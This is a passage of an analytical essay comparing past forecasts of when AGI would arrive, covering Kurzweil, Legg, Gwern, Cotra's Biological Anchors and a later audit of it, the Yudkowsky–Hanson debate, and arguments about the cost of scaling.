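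Kurzweil also tied two other forecasts to the trend. He expected a machine to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029. A publisher's note in Kurzweil, *The Singularity is Nearer*, traces his forecast of human-level intelligence by that year to his books of 1999 and 2005. For 2045 he forecast the "singularity", a change in society so large and fast that people today cannot foresee what comes after it. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument for 2045 as an extrapolation of hardware plus a guess about how much machine computation it would take to transform society. In that argument, 1,000 dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second by the early 2030s. The world was already spending more than 100 billion dollars a year on computing. At the 2030s price, that sum would buy 10²⁵ calculations per second,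 which equals a billion human brains by Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power.

In a Science Friday interview about his 2024 book, he kept both his 2029 and 2045 predictions, and said that most people now expected the 2029 milestone to come sooner.

Kurzweil's figure for the brain is 100 times Moravec's 1998 figure and 1,000 times his 1988 figure, but all three calculations imply that affordable hardware would match the brain between the early 2020s and 2030. Errors about the brain have little effect on the date because, if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a thousandfold difference in the estimate moves it by only ten years. Agreement between the forecasts is therefore weak support for any of them, since they all extrapolate much the same price trend. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar material in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) to argue that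 superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century.

### Legg's forecast, then and now

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, reviewed his predictions on his blog at the end of every year. In his December 2009 post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he extended a graph of the fastest supercomputers to about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He also noted that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could already do around 10¹³ operations per second on suitable calculations. This matched Moravec's 1988 estimate for the whole brain, two decades earlier than Moravec had forecast for a desktop computer.

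Legg concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. Hardware still mattered to him because faster computers help researchers search for algorithms and make it possible to use inefficient ones. His forecast was therefore based only partly on compute, and the rest came from neuroscience and machine learning. Researchers told him they would understand within ten years how the brain learns from reward. He thought the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, was a much harder problem, but he guessed that artificial networks would be able to perform its functions within the same ten years.

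For a decade Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In the 2009 post he turned this into a probability distribution, with 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the mean, and a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman, who also writes about the future of AI, replied in the comments that to be so confident, Legg needed to explain why other well-informed people disagreed. He named the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum as one who disagreed very strongly. "Let's hope that he's right," Legg answered. Legg had asked only a few people and admitted that he had probably picked ones who thought as he did.

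Legg thought AGI would be dangerous if it arrived when he predicted. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, describes a talk Legg gave that October. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would do 10¹⁵ operations per second and that researchers would have strong learning algorithms and understand the brain's reward system. Some group would then get promising results and be given time on a supercomputer a thousand times faster, where its nearly human-level program might suddenly become superhuman. Legg did not expect anybody to have a practical theory of how to make such a machine safe by then. Pinker and the hardware sceptics found their views about computing power reassuring, but Legg's forecast implied a deadline for developing that theory.

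Legg was still giving dates 17 years later, with a more careful definition of AGI. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and gives it a 50% chance by 2028. Full AGI, which could also match exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

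In September 2026 OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, citing OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra. Legg disagreed and kept his estimate at 50%, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Financial Times. He had predicted in 2009 that when AGI did arrive, sceptics would deny it.

Legg's forecasts have changed more than they appear to. In 2009 he gave a distribution with a mean of 2028, spread mostly over 18 years. In September 2026 he put a 50% chance on AGI arriving within a period of little more than two years at most, which is a far bolder claim. The most likely year in his 2009 forecast, 2025, has passed without AGI by his own judgement. But if minimal AGI arrives in 2027, he will have missed by only two years with a forecast made before AlexNet, which would be remarkable. We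 would learn less from it about whether compute is enough, because Legg had made the date depend on finding algorithms.

### Gwern and the scaling hypothesis

Gwern was sceptical when he first took an interest in AI in 2004. Dates like 2028 seemed impossibly far off, and the argument from hardware looked like numerology because there was no general algorithm that could use the extra computing power. GPT-3 changed his mind, and he adopted what *The Scaling Hypothesis* calls the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a design that keeps improving with size, they can train ever larger networks on ever more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on everything at once.

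He contrasted this with a weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, in which each part of a mind needs its own algorithm and compute is mainly useful for finding those algorithms. Gwern's phrase for this use of compute comes from Legg's 2009 post.

Gwern argues that predicting text should lead to intelligence because the easy parts of the task run out. A network first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then grammar, and each step removes a large share of its errors. The remaining errors are rare and harder to fix. To avoid writing that ice cream melts in a freezer, or that a character who has died is talking ten sentences later, the network needs something like knowledge of freezers and death. Such mistakes barely affect the average score. Always getting "he" and "she" right, instead of guessing, would improve it by less than 0.02 bits per character. The last small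 improvements in prediction may therefore require most of what people call understanding. Pinker's example of Mabel, who is alive in the morning and the evening but possibly not at noon, is one of these rare, difficult errors.

Gwern admitted that the argument had never convinced him by itself. It might have taken more text than exists, or networks too large to build. What persuaded him was how regularly the errors shrank. The measure of error is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token, and for GPT-3's family of models it followed a simple formula:

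loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. For a model with 1,000 times the compute, it gives about 1.24. Each thousandfold increase cuts the loss by about 28%, as long as the formula holds.

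The formula could not date AGI, because nobody knew which abilities come with a given loss. Gwern asked what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do and answered, "I don't know." He also knew of nobody who had made numerical predictions of GPT-3's abilities. For dates he went back to Moravec, who had predicted that hardware would be cheap enough for simple animal-like systems in the 2010s and for the first nearly human ones in the 2020s. AlexNet fitted this timetable well, since a graduate student trained it in 2012 on a computer that cost perhaps 1,500 dollars, close to the price at which Moravec had expected AI research to take off. But Gwern's own forecast was only that the 2020s would be "quite interesting".

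He returned to the subject in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) and found that the trend had held for two years. He also listed what could break it, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where many of the world's chips are made. An invasion would set chips back by years, and he wrote that one could then forget about the forecasts of AGI in 2029.

Gwern expected large companies to be too frightened of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and its rivals rushed to follow. Gwern later marked this as his most important wrong prediction. The amount of compute that goes into AI depends on the price of chips and on how much companies are willing to spend, and neither Moravec's curves nor the formula for loss includes companies' willingness to spend.

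### Cotra's Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, did include it. Her 2020 report, usually known as Biological Anchors or Bio Anchors, forecast when someone could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Most readers treated the result as a forecast of AGI. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains the model and checks it against later data.

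Cotra first estimated how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Since nobody had built one, she used several comparisons with biology, the anchors of the title. The main ones imagine a neural network that does about as much calculation per second as a human brain. The compute needed to train it is then a product of three numbers:

training FLOP = FLOP per second of activity × seconds per training example × number of examples

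The middle term depends on the kind of task the system has to learn. A network that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that learns to run a company might get none for months. A year contains about 30 million seconds, so with the same number of examples, learning from year-long tasks takes about 30 million times as much compute as learning from one-second tasks. Nobody knew which kind of training AGI would need, so Cotra made separate estimates for short, medium and long tasks.

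Other anchors covered more extreme possibilities. At the low end, Cotra counted the calculations a brain performs between birth and adulthood, as if a machine could learn as efficiently as a child. Another anchor used the size of the human genome as a guide to the size of the network. For the high end, she counted the calculations in the brains of all the animals that ever lived, on the theory that repeating evolution would surely be enough. The total is more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and nematode worms are so numerous that the estimate could ignore every other animal. Cotra weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it and combined them into one probability distribution.

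She then forecast how quickly developers would close the gap between GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and these targets. Companies could spend more on a training run, each dollar could buy more FLOP as chips improved, and better algorithms could make each FLOP more effective. She multiplied these three factors to get the growth of effective compute, then compared that growth with the distribution of targets to get a probability for each year. The median fell in the early 2050s (2053 in the retrospective's account).

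Cotra's claim was more careful than "compute is enough". She argued that by the time people could afford to build transformative AI by scaling up the kind of network used in 2020, somebody would probably have done so or found a cheaper way. This reasoning makes the date closer to a soft upper limit than to a best guess. But she also saw reasons why the date might be too early, such as a shortage of suitable training data, and in the end she treated the median as a rough central estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI, objected that AGI might come from a method to which none of her numbers applied.

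### A simplified example

The following calculation is a simplified illustration, not Cotra's own. Suppose AGI needs 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion (10¹²) times GPT-3's training compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, reaching that level takes 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of g years. Starting from 2020, it would take about 22 years at 3.6 times a year, giving a date of 2042, and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year, giving 2032.

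The next table shows what happens if the target is wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

| Compute needed, relative to GPT-3 | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ times | 16 | 9 |
| 10¹² times | 22 | 12 |
| 10¹⁵ times | 27 | 15 |

At the slower growth rate, a thousandfold error in the compute target moves the forecast date by about five years, while getting the growth rate wrong moves it by ten. The growth rates therefore affected the date more than the anchors did, though critics tended to focus on the anchors because comparisons with worms and genomes look absurd.

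The example assumes that growth never slows. Cotra's model kept spending from outgrowing the economy and spread its probability over many targets, some far beyond 10³⁵ FLOP. Both features help explain why her median was later than 2042.

### What the audit found

Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. It added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox used data from Epoch AI to compare Davidson's assumptions with what had happened since 2020. Astral Codex Ten reports the results and applies most of them to Cotra's model as well.

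Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, which is impressive because few people in 2020 expected companies to build data centres on the scale that followed. Both left out the growth in compute that came from developers running training for longer. Their large error was underestimating progress in algorithms. The models assumed that better methods would make training about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was about 200%, a threefold gain every year. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it grew 10.7 times. Physical compute alone grew about 3.6 times a year, which matched their forecast for hardware and algorithms combined.

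Of the two errors, underestimating algorithmic progress mattered more. Total growth of 3.6 times a year with an algorithmic factor of 1.3 implies that physical compute grows about 2.8 times a year, while the actual figure was 3.6. Correcting only the algorithmic factor, from 1.3 to 3.0, raises total growth to about 8.3 times a year and closes the gap in the simplified example in 13 years instead of 22. Correcting the growth of physical compute as well saves only about one more year.

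Cotra warned in her report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 OpenAI study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than before. Hernandez and Brown retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The compute needed halved about every 16 months.

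Halving every 16 months is a gain of nearly 70% a year. Cotra chose a lower figure, 30%, because image classification was a narrow task with a clear score, and many researchers were working directly on improving it. Nobody could work directly on improving a transformative AI that didn't exist yet, and building one might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also had a colleague's summary of an older study of six other areas of computing, which suggested halving times between 13 and 36 months. A 30% annual gain means halving about every 32 months, near the slow end of that range.

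The adjustment was reasonable, but it went in the wrong direction. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on some tasks than on others, and that it is slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made most of the available improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and progress was faster at the frontier, where there was still much to improve. But Cotra's discount explains only about a third of the error. If she had used the 70% figure unchanged, the gap in the simplified example would have taken about 18 years to close, which is still much longer than the later data implied.

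The anchors turned out to matter less. METR, which tests AI systems, measures their abilities by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. By 2026 the best systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, and they were progressing from tasks that take several hours towards tasks that take a full day. By most accounts they were still not AGI, so being able to do tasks lasting seconds was not enough for AGI. Tasks lasting years looked longer than necessary, since people can split most projects into shorter pieces. According to Astral Codex Ten, the short and long estimates were each off by at least a factor of ten, but the errors cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, barely changes the result.

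When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, its predicted date for AGI moved from 2043 to about 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches what many people in the field now expect. Those people have seen the same growth in compute and algorithms, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the date. The audit tested the model's growth rates, but only AGI's arrival or failure to arrive can test the claim that AGI arrives when effective compute reaches the target. The 2030 date also assumes that companies will keep increasing their spending as quickly as they did in the early 2020s.

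By 2022, well before the audit, Cotra had moved her median to 2040, 13 years earlier than the retrospective's figure for her original report. That is a large change for two years, though a median in the 2050s had always allowed for AGI to come sooner.

The more serious fault was that the original model put the chance of AGI by about 2030, the date many forecasters now consider most likely, at less than 10%. The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that an elaborate model really depended on one or two numbers. He thought Moore's Law was the decisive one, but he mentioned in passing that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found the more general problem two years after the report came out. Cotra had treated her targets as uncertain but entered the halving times for chip prices and algorithms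 as single fixed values. Treating those as uncertain too would have raised the probability of AGI in the early 2030s, even with the same anchors.

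## The view that ideas set the pace, so compute gives no date

A forecaster who uses compute to predict when AGI will arrive needs an estimate of how much compute AGI requires. Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra all based theirs on biology. Other writers argue that this requirement is not fixed, because it falls as researchers learn more about how to build minds. Nobody can graph that knowledge, so even a perfect forecast of computing power would not give a date.

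Eliezer Yudkowsky has made this case the longest. As a teenager he repeated dates like Moravec's. In a 2008 blog post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he explains that he stopped because he had realised that "how much hardware you needed depended on how smart you were".

### Insight, content and hardware

The post is part of a long exchange between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about foom, or runaway self-improvement by an AI. Hanson saw less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century.

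Yudkowsky believed that one or two insights into the design of a mind might be enough for such a jump. His main evidence was that humans and chimpanzees still have almost the same brain areas after separating about five million years ago, yet chimpanzees do no science. He took this to suggest that a small change in design can have enormous effects.

Hanson credited human success to culture, because language let people pass on what they had learned and knowledge accumulated. He expected AI to grow the same way, through a vast store of content and "thousands of small insights" from many builders and users. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive,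 even at improving the tools themselves, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

Hanson valued content, so he admired Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a logical database by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood nothing, and wrote that he would not fear it "even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon".

They also disagreed about hardware. In 2008 Yudkowsky guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996. He reasoned that neurons fire only about 100 times a second, and that evolution's workarounds for such slow parts must waste a great deal of computation. He said the guess had "no real numbers behind it". Hanson wrote less about hardware, but in July 2011, the year before AlexNet, he observed that AI had mostly succeeded when cheaper hardware let researchers "implement old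 methods more vigorously".

### How the predictions fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) reviews the debate and picks out the predictions that later events could test. For each one, the reviewer asked who would have been more surprised by what followed, someone who believed Yudkowsky or someone who believed Hanson.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Who was closer |
|---|---|---|---|
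| Is Cyc promising? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or a computer copy of a brain? | AI | Probably the copy | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI systems share what they have learned? | Hardly at all | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Will an improvement to one system help others? | Hardly at all | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter more than compute? | Yes, by far | No | Hanson |
| Does AI need the knowledge people have built up? | Not much | Yes | Unclear |
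| Will progress come from a few big insights? | Yes | No, from many small ones | Unclear |

The reviewer judged that Hanson did a little better overall, though the sample is small and a reader who gives Cyc enough weight could call it a draw.

The review judges that AlexNet and the surge in training compute that followed it fit Hanson's description better than Yudkowsky's. Even a start-up trying to use little hardware now needs machines more powerful than any supercomputer of 2008. Yudkowsky, whom the review quotes, says researchers used so much compute because of their own "cognitive limitations" and that nothing in computer science required it.

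That defence may be true, since the desktop estimate was about the best possible methods and nobody knows what those could do. But forecasts depend on what researchers actually do, and researchers found it easier to buy compute than to find the methods that would have made it unnecessary.

Some readers of the review thought it undervalued ideas. One argued that researchers in 2008 would have got further with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, than with modern chips. Nobody can test that, but Epoch AI's later growth rates suggest that both the reviewer and this reader overstated their case, because better methods and extra hardware contributed similar amounts to progress.

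The unclear verdicts depend on which AI systems one counts. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without studying human games and beat earlier programs that had. GPT-4 is evidence for the other side, since it learned from a large share of what people have written. Yudkowsky also said that GPT-3, a simple design that handles many kinds of task, had vindicated him beyond his expectations. The reviewer searched the debate for the prediction he described and could not find it.

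### Why the brain's computing power gives no date

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky applied his view to Cotra's report. He wrote the essay as an imaginary conversation with a series of forecasters, starting with Moravec in 1988. It is a little unfair to Moravec because it has him expect human-level AI in about 2010, when he actually forecast only the hardware for that date.

According to Yudkowsky, the date of AGI depends on the computing power available each year, what researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. AGI becomes possible when the available computing power rises to meet the requirement, which falls as knowledge grows. The available computing power is easy to graph, and the forecasters had graphed only that. Knowledge has no sensible unit, and we know almost nothing about how much computing power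 AGI requires at each level of it.

The brain's computing power doesn't show how much AGI will need, because it shows only what evolution's design uses, and engineers will not copy that design. Yudkowsky compared predicting AGI from the brain's computing power to predicting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected AGI to arrive when computers could draw 20 watts. We can see that the energy comparison is silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thought comparing computing power would seem just as silly if we knew how brains and future machines use it.

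He illustrated the falling requirement with a thought experiment. Someone in 1960 with unlimited computing power might have had no quicker route to AGI than re-running evolution, which would take about 10⁴³ operations. By 2020 researchers had gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. He estimated that this cut the number of operations needed about ten-billion-fold, and he saw no reason why it should be the last such reduction.

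Cotra's model assumed that better methods would steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result, but Yudkowsky objected that new methods do not work this way. Applied backwards, the assumption implies that someone using only the techniques of 2006 could have matched any deep-learning result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute. But in 2006, networks with many layers mostly failed to train, so researchers could not make good use of extra compute. The winning entry in a 2007 contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 separate models because its makers had no good way to put the same effort into one large model.

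This history is less clear-cut than he suggests. The handwritten-digit record of 2010 came from running old methods on a graphics card, so some of the progress that seemed in 2006 to need a new idea actually needed better hardware. The general point still holds, since nobody has shown that 50 times the compute would have turned the methods of 2006 into GPT-3.

### The either/or argument for an earlier date

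Yudkowsky also thought a date in the 2050s was too late. If current methods could not reach AGI before then, he argued, researchers would have three decades to find a method that needed less compute, and a strong incentive to do so. He therefore expected AGI to come earlier, either because current methods would work sooner than Cotra expected or because better ones would replace them.

Suppose, for illustration, that current methods have a 50% chance of producing AGI by 2050, and that researchers have an independent 40% chance by then of finding a route that needs less compute. AGI fails to arrive by 2050 only if both fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. The chance of AGI by 2050 is then 70%, and the median date moves from 2050 to an earlier year.

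Cotra had made part of this argument herself, when she said that somebody would probably have found a cheaper way by the time her method became affordable. She and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far that should move the date. Yudkowsky also suspected that simply enlarging GPT-3's design would stop bringing improvements at about the level he expected of GPT-4. In that case the 2050s are not an upper limit either, and AGI might have to wait a century for a new idea. His imaginary opponents raised this objection, and he admitted that it had "some justice". He then separated his claim that biological estimates give very little information about the date from his claim that Cotra's date looked too late, which he based on his own view of AI.

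The either/or argument would also have failed in 1988. Someone using it then would have told Moravec that engineers were bound to find a method that needed less computing power than the brain's, and that AGI would therefore arrive before 2010. Yudkowsky gave this objection some weight. He had made a similar mistake in 1999, when, aged nineteen, he called 2020 "the most realistic estimate" for an AI that improves itself far beyond human ability.

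### Why the argument led to more alarm

Pinker and Yudkowsky agree that more computing power does not by itself produce intelligence, but they disagree about what else is needed. Pinker thinks it also requires knowledge of the world, which no single discovery could supply, so he sees no reason to expect a sudden jump. Yudkowsky thinks it requires a better general method of acquiring knowledge, which one research group might discover.

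If he is right, a longer wait for the discovery makes AGI's arrival more sudden and more dangerous, because chips keep improving in the meantime and whoever finds the method will already have far more hardware than it needs. In 2008 he wrote that computing hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that getting AI right could produce a huge, abrupt jolt.

Yudkowsky also argued that AGI might arrive with little warning. He said some people still thought powered flight and nuclear weapons were fifty years away when they were two years away, and he recommended planning for no more than two years' notice of AGI. He joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science," under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew this law was exactly true, we would know only that the danger was growing, and we couldn't calculate when the world would end without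 knowing today's minimum.

He also argued against the idea that an uncertain forecaster should choose a later date. One of his characters argues that spreading the probability over more years is humbler, and that this pushes the median back. Yudkowsky replies with a forecast whose median is 50,000 years away. Its probability is spread extremely widely, but it is not humble, because it implies near-certainty that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Doubt about a model is a reason to take both earlier and later dates seriously.

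Much of the alarm comes from premises other than the need for new ideas. Hanson also thought that AI needed many more ideas, but he expected them to be small and to spread quickly among competitors, and he put the chance of a sudden takeover below 1%. Yudkowsky's alarm depends on the missing ideas being few, powerful and easy to keep within one group. The 2023 review found that the evidence on the number of missing ideas was unclear and that the evidence on sharing favoured Hanson.

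### Aaronson's change of mind

Scott Aaronson once held a calmer version of the same view, that computing power was useless without a long research programme. Deep learning, which he admits he failed to foresee, made him reconsider.

In the 2022 comment reproduced in *No one had predicted GPT-3. How do you update your priors?*, he wrote that Kurzweil's thesis had "contained more rightness than almost anyone imagined back in 2000". But he said that new ideas such as the transformer had also played a part, and that nobody yet knew whether the thesis held all the way to AGI.

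Aaronson added that Yudkowsky had told him over dinner that he hadn't predicted the success of scaling either. Yudkowsky had already worried about AGI in general, and after seeing scaling succeed he concluded that it was closer than he had thought and that humanity was doomed. Aaronson, who had thought that people need not worry, came to think that they should. Both had believed that AGI required new ideas, then found that existing ideas went further than they had expected.

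The blogger who reproduced the comment drew a different lesson. He compared AI to a string of 10,000 Christmas lights wired so that none will shine until every bulb works. He thought GPT-3 might have replaced a hundred dead bulbs, but that we don't know how many remain. Before the AI winter of the 1980s, which he lived through, he had expected a computer to give an interesting reading of a Shakespeare play within 20 years. His comparison is a fair warning against assuming that AGI is one step away, but unlike the string of lights, AI can do useful or harmful things before it is finished.

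### The dispute of 2026

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reopened the argument in 2026 with his retrospective on Cotra's report. He concluded that she had been right about how AI would progress, since improvement had come from building giant data centres, effective compute had remained a useful measure, and the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. Alexander counted only one break in the trends since the report. In about 2024, developers began to train models to use much more test-time compute, and the length of the tasks that AI could complete started to grow faster. He thought this change was too small to count as a paradigm shift.

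He still gave Yudkowsky credit for arguing that a 2050s date could prove too late in either of two ways. Deep learning had succeeded sooner than Cotra expected, which was one of them.

One critic replied that test-time compute was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had described, and that he had made the better forecast. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the one before. AI kept improving quickly anyway, so forecasts based only on training compute missed part of the cause. Others answered that progress from test-time compute is limited. A developer pays for training once but for test-time compute with every answer, and on hard problems the bill can soon exceed the cost of hiring a person.

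Yudkowsky's essay contains two standards for settling this, and they give different results. The stricter one is that AGI's builders would take a route his opponents did not know, possibly with major parts that are not neural networks. The leading systems are still large neural networks trained by gradient descent, so that standard has not been met. But he also wrote that even a modest advance within deep learning would undo Cotra's calculation if it reduced the compute needed by more than half in two years. Epoch AI measured a threefold annual gain, which halves the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. He was right by that second standard, and would have been even without test-time compute.

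The timing favours Alexander on a narrower point, because a change that began in about 2024 cannot explain why progress since 2020 had been faster than Cotra's model predicted. When Crox corrected the growth rates in the successor to her model, its forecast moved to about 2030 without any allowance for a new paradigm.

However, the rate that most needed correcting was that of improvement in methods, which Yudkowsky had singled out as the hard one to forecast. He was wrong that no single efficiency figure could capture this progress even roughly. He had also warned that people can always find, in hindsight, some trend that events followed, though nobody could have identified it beforehand. Cotra did identify the right trend in advance, but got its speed wrong.

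### A forecast without a date

It is hard to say that Yudkowsky forecast better than Cotra, because he avoided making a forecast that could be scored. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity" and said only that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2040 would fit that equally well. He mentioned 2040, followed by three question marks, but only as a rough limit on when the world would end if gradient descent were enough to end it.

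Cotra took a much larger risk of being shown wrong, because she gave probabilities. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's 2022 essay on her report, lists her chances of transformative AI as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. If it arrives in 2030, she will have given at most a 10% chance to its arriving that early. Yudkowsky will deserve some credit for saying that her forecast was too late, but he gave no probabilities to compare with hers.

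In side remarks, he doubted that mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into specialised parts, would prove useful, and he suspected that GPT-3's design would level off near GPT-4. Developers of large language models have since adopted mixture-of-experts widely. His suspicion about GPT-3's design is harder to judge. Models are now far better than GPT-4, but their developers changed the training methods as well as adding compute.

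He came closest to giving a date in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. According to Alexander's essay, the bet was at even odds on 2030 and not entirely serious.

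## Whether deep learning stopped improving when it was scaled up

Yudkowsky mentioned only in passing that the gains from scaling up GPT-3's design might level off. Other sceptics argued mainly that deep learning would reach a limit, and they gave reasons specific enough to check.

### A ceiling in image recognition

In May 2018 OpenAI published a chart supporting its estimate that training compute had grown 300,000-fold since AlexNet. The machine-vision researcher Filip Piekniewski (2018) soon used the chart to argue against deep learning, writing in *AI winter is well on its way* that it "indicates the exact opposite" of what OpenAI meant it to show.

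Piekniewski guessed that some networks of 2018 had 1,000 times as many parameters as AlexNet, but he thought they were plainly not even 100 times as capable. Image classifiers had stopped improving much once they used roughly 100 times AlexNet's compute. The systems that used the most compute were game players such as AlphaGo Zero, which could generate their own training data by playing in simulation. Real-world tasks didn't allow this, so he expected extra compute to achieve little there.

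He also cited other signs of decline, chiefly the troubles of self-driving cars. He counted the tweets of Andrew Ng, a leading promoter of deep learning, which had fallen from 0.8 a day in 2016 to under 0.3 in 2018. He thought an AI winter was coming, "perhaps sooner rather than later", but compared its timing to that of a stock market crash and named no year.

The chart plots training compute against time and doesn't measure how well any system works, so Piekniewski needed another source for that. For vision he used ImageNet, the image collection used in AlexNet's contest. His figure of 100 was fair. By OpenAI's calculations, the classifiers VGG and ResNet used about 20 times AlexNet's compute, and Xception, which was slightly more accurate, used nearly 900 times as much as AlexNet. He was also right that accuracy had flattened.

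Scores on ImageNet flattened because the test had little room left for improvement. AlexNet was already right about 85% of the time by the contest's measure, and later networks removed most of the remaining errors. After that, more compute could not raise the score by much, even if it might have made networks better at other tasks. Piekniewski himself wrote that researchers had "effectively solved" ImageNet, which is a good reason not to use it to measure further progress. Testing whether more compute still helps requires a task that the best systems still do badly.

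His standard was also too high. According to the formula for GPT-3's family of models, a thousandfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 28%. Scaling therefore always has diminishing returns in a sense, but the extra compute could be worth buying without making a network 1,000 times as capable.

He was partly right about data. A larger network does need more examples, and the supply of labelled photographs was limited. But ordinary unlabelled text was another large source besides simulated games, and GPT-3 could learn from it. Piekniewski came close to seeing this when he complained that a label carries far less information than the image it describes, and proposed training networks to predict everything they perceive. Language models do something similar with text, though he thought the idea required a different paradigm and was working on his own design for vision.

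Researchers also did not have to keep redesigning networks for each task, as he had expected they would. Gwern had once been interested in automated searches for better network designs, but his 2022 *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* calls them a waste of compute compared with enlarging a standard model. That model was usually the transformer, which was itself a new idea. OpenAI had listed it in an appendix to the same 2018 post, among important results that needed only modest compute. Training it took about 15 times as much compute as training AlexNet.

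Test scores misled people again when GPT-3 came out. Gwern recalls that many researchers scoffed at training a model over 100 times larger than GPT-2 for moderate gains on benchmarks. Within half a year, samples of GPT-3's writing had changed their minds. Piekniewski gave no date for the AI winter he thought might come soon, so his prediction can't strictly fail, but more than eight years have passed without one.

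### The trillion-dollar training run

OpenAI's chart also inspired an argument about cost. If compute doubled every 3.4 months, it grew more than tenfold a year. Chip prices were falling far more slowly, so the cost of the largest experiments had to rise almost as fast as their compute.

Ryan Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford to continue this trend. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about 10 million dollars. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on which price record one extended, so the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Amazon and Google each had research budgets of around 20 billion dollars a year. If one of them spent all of it on a single experiment, it could keep up with the trend for about four years. If the US government spent 200 billion dollars,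 or 1% of GDP, the share it had spent on the Manhattan Project, the trend could continue for little more than another year. Even special chips that made computation 1,000 times cheaper would add only three or four years.

An experiment's cost has to grow tenfold five times to go from 10 million dollars to a trillion, which takes 5.6 to 7 years at Carey's rates. That puts the first trillion-dollar experiment between early 2024 and mid-2025. Between about 2018 and 2021, a few people who followed the field used this kind of calculation to forecast that the growth would have to end by about 2025, because nobody would pay a trillion dollars, and that an AI winter would follow unless AGI came first.

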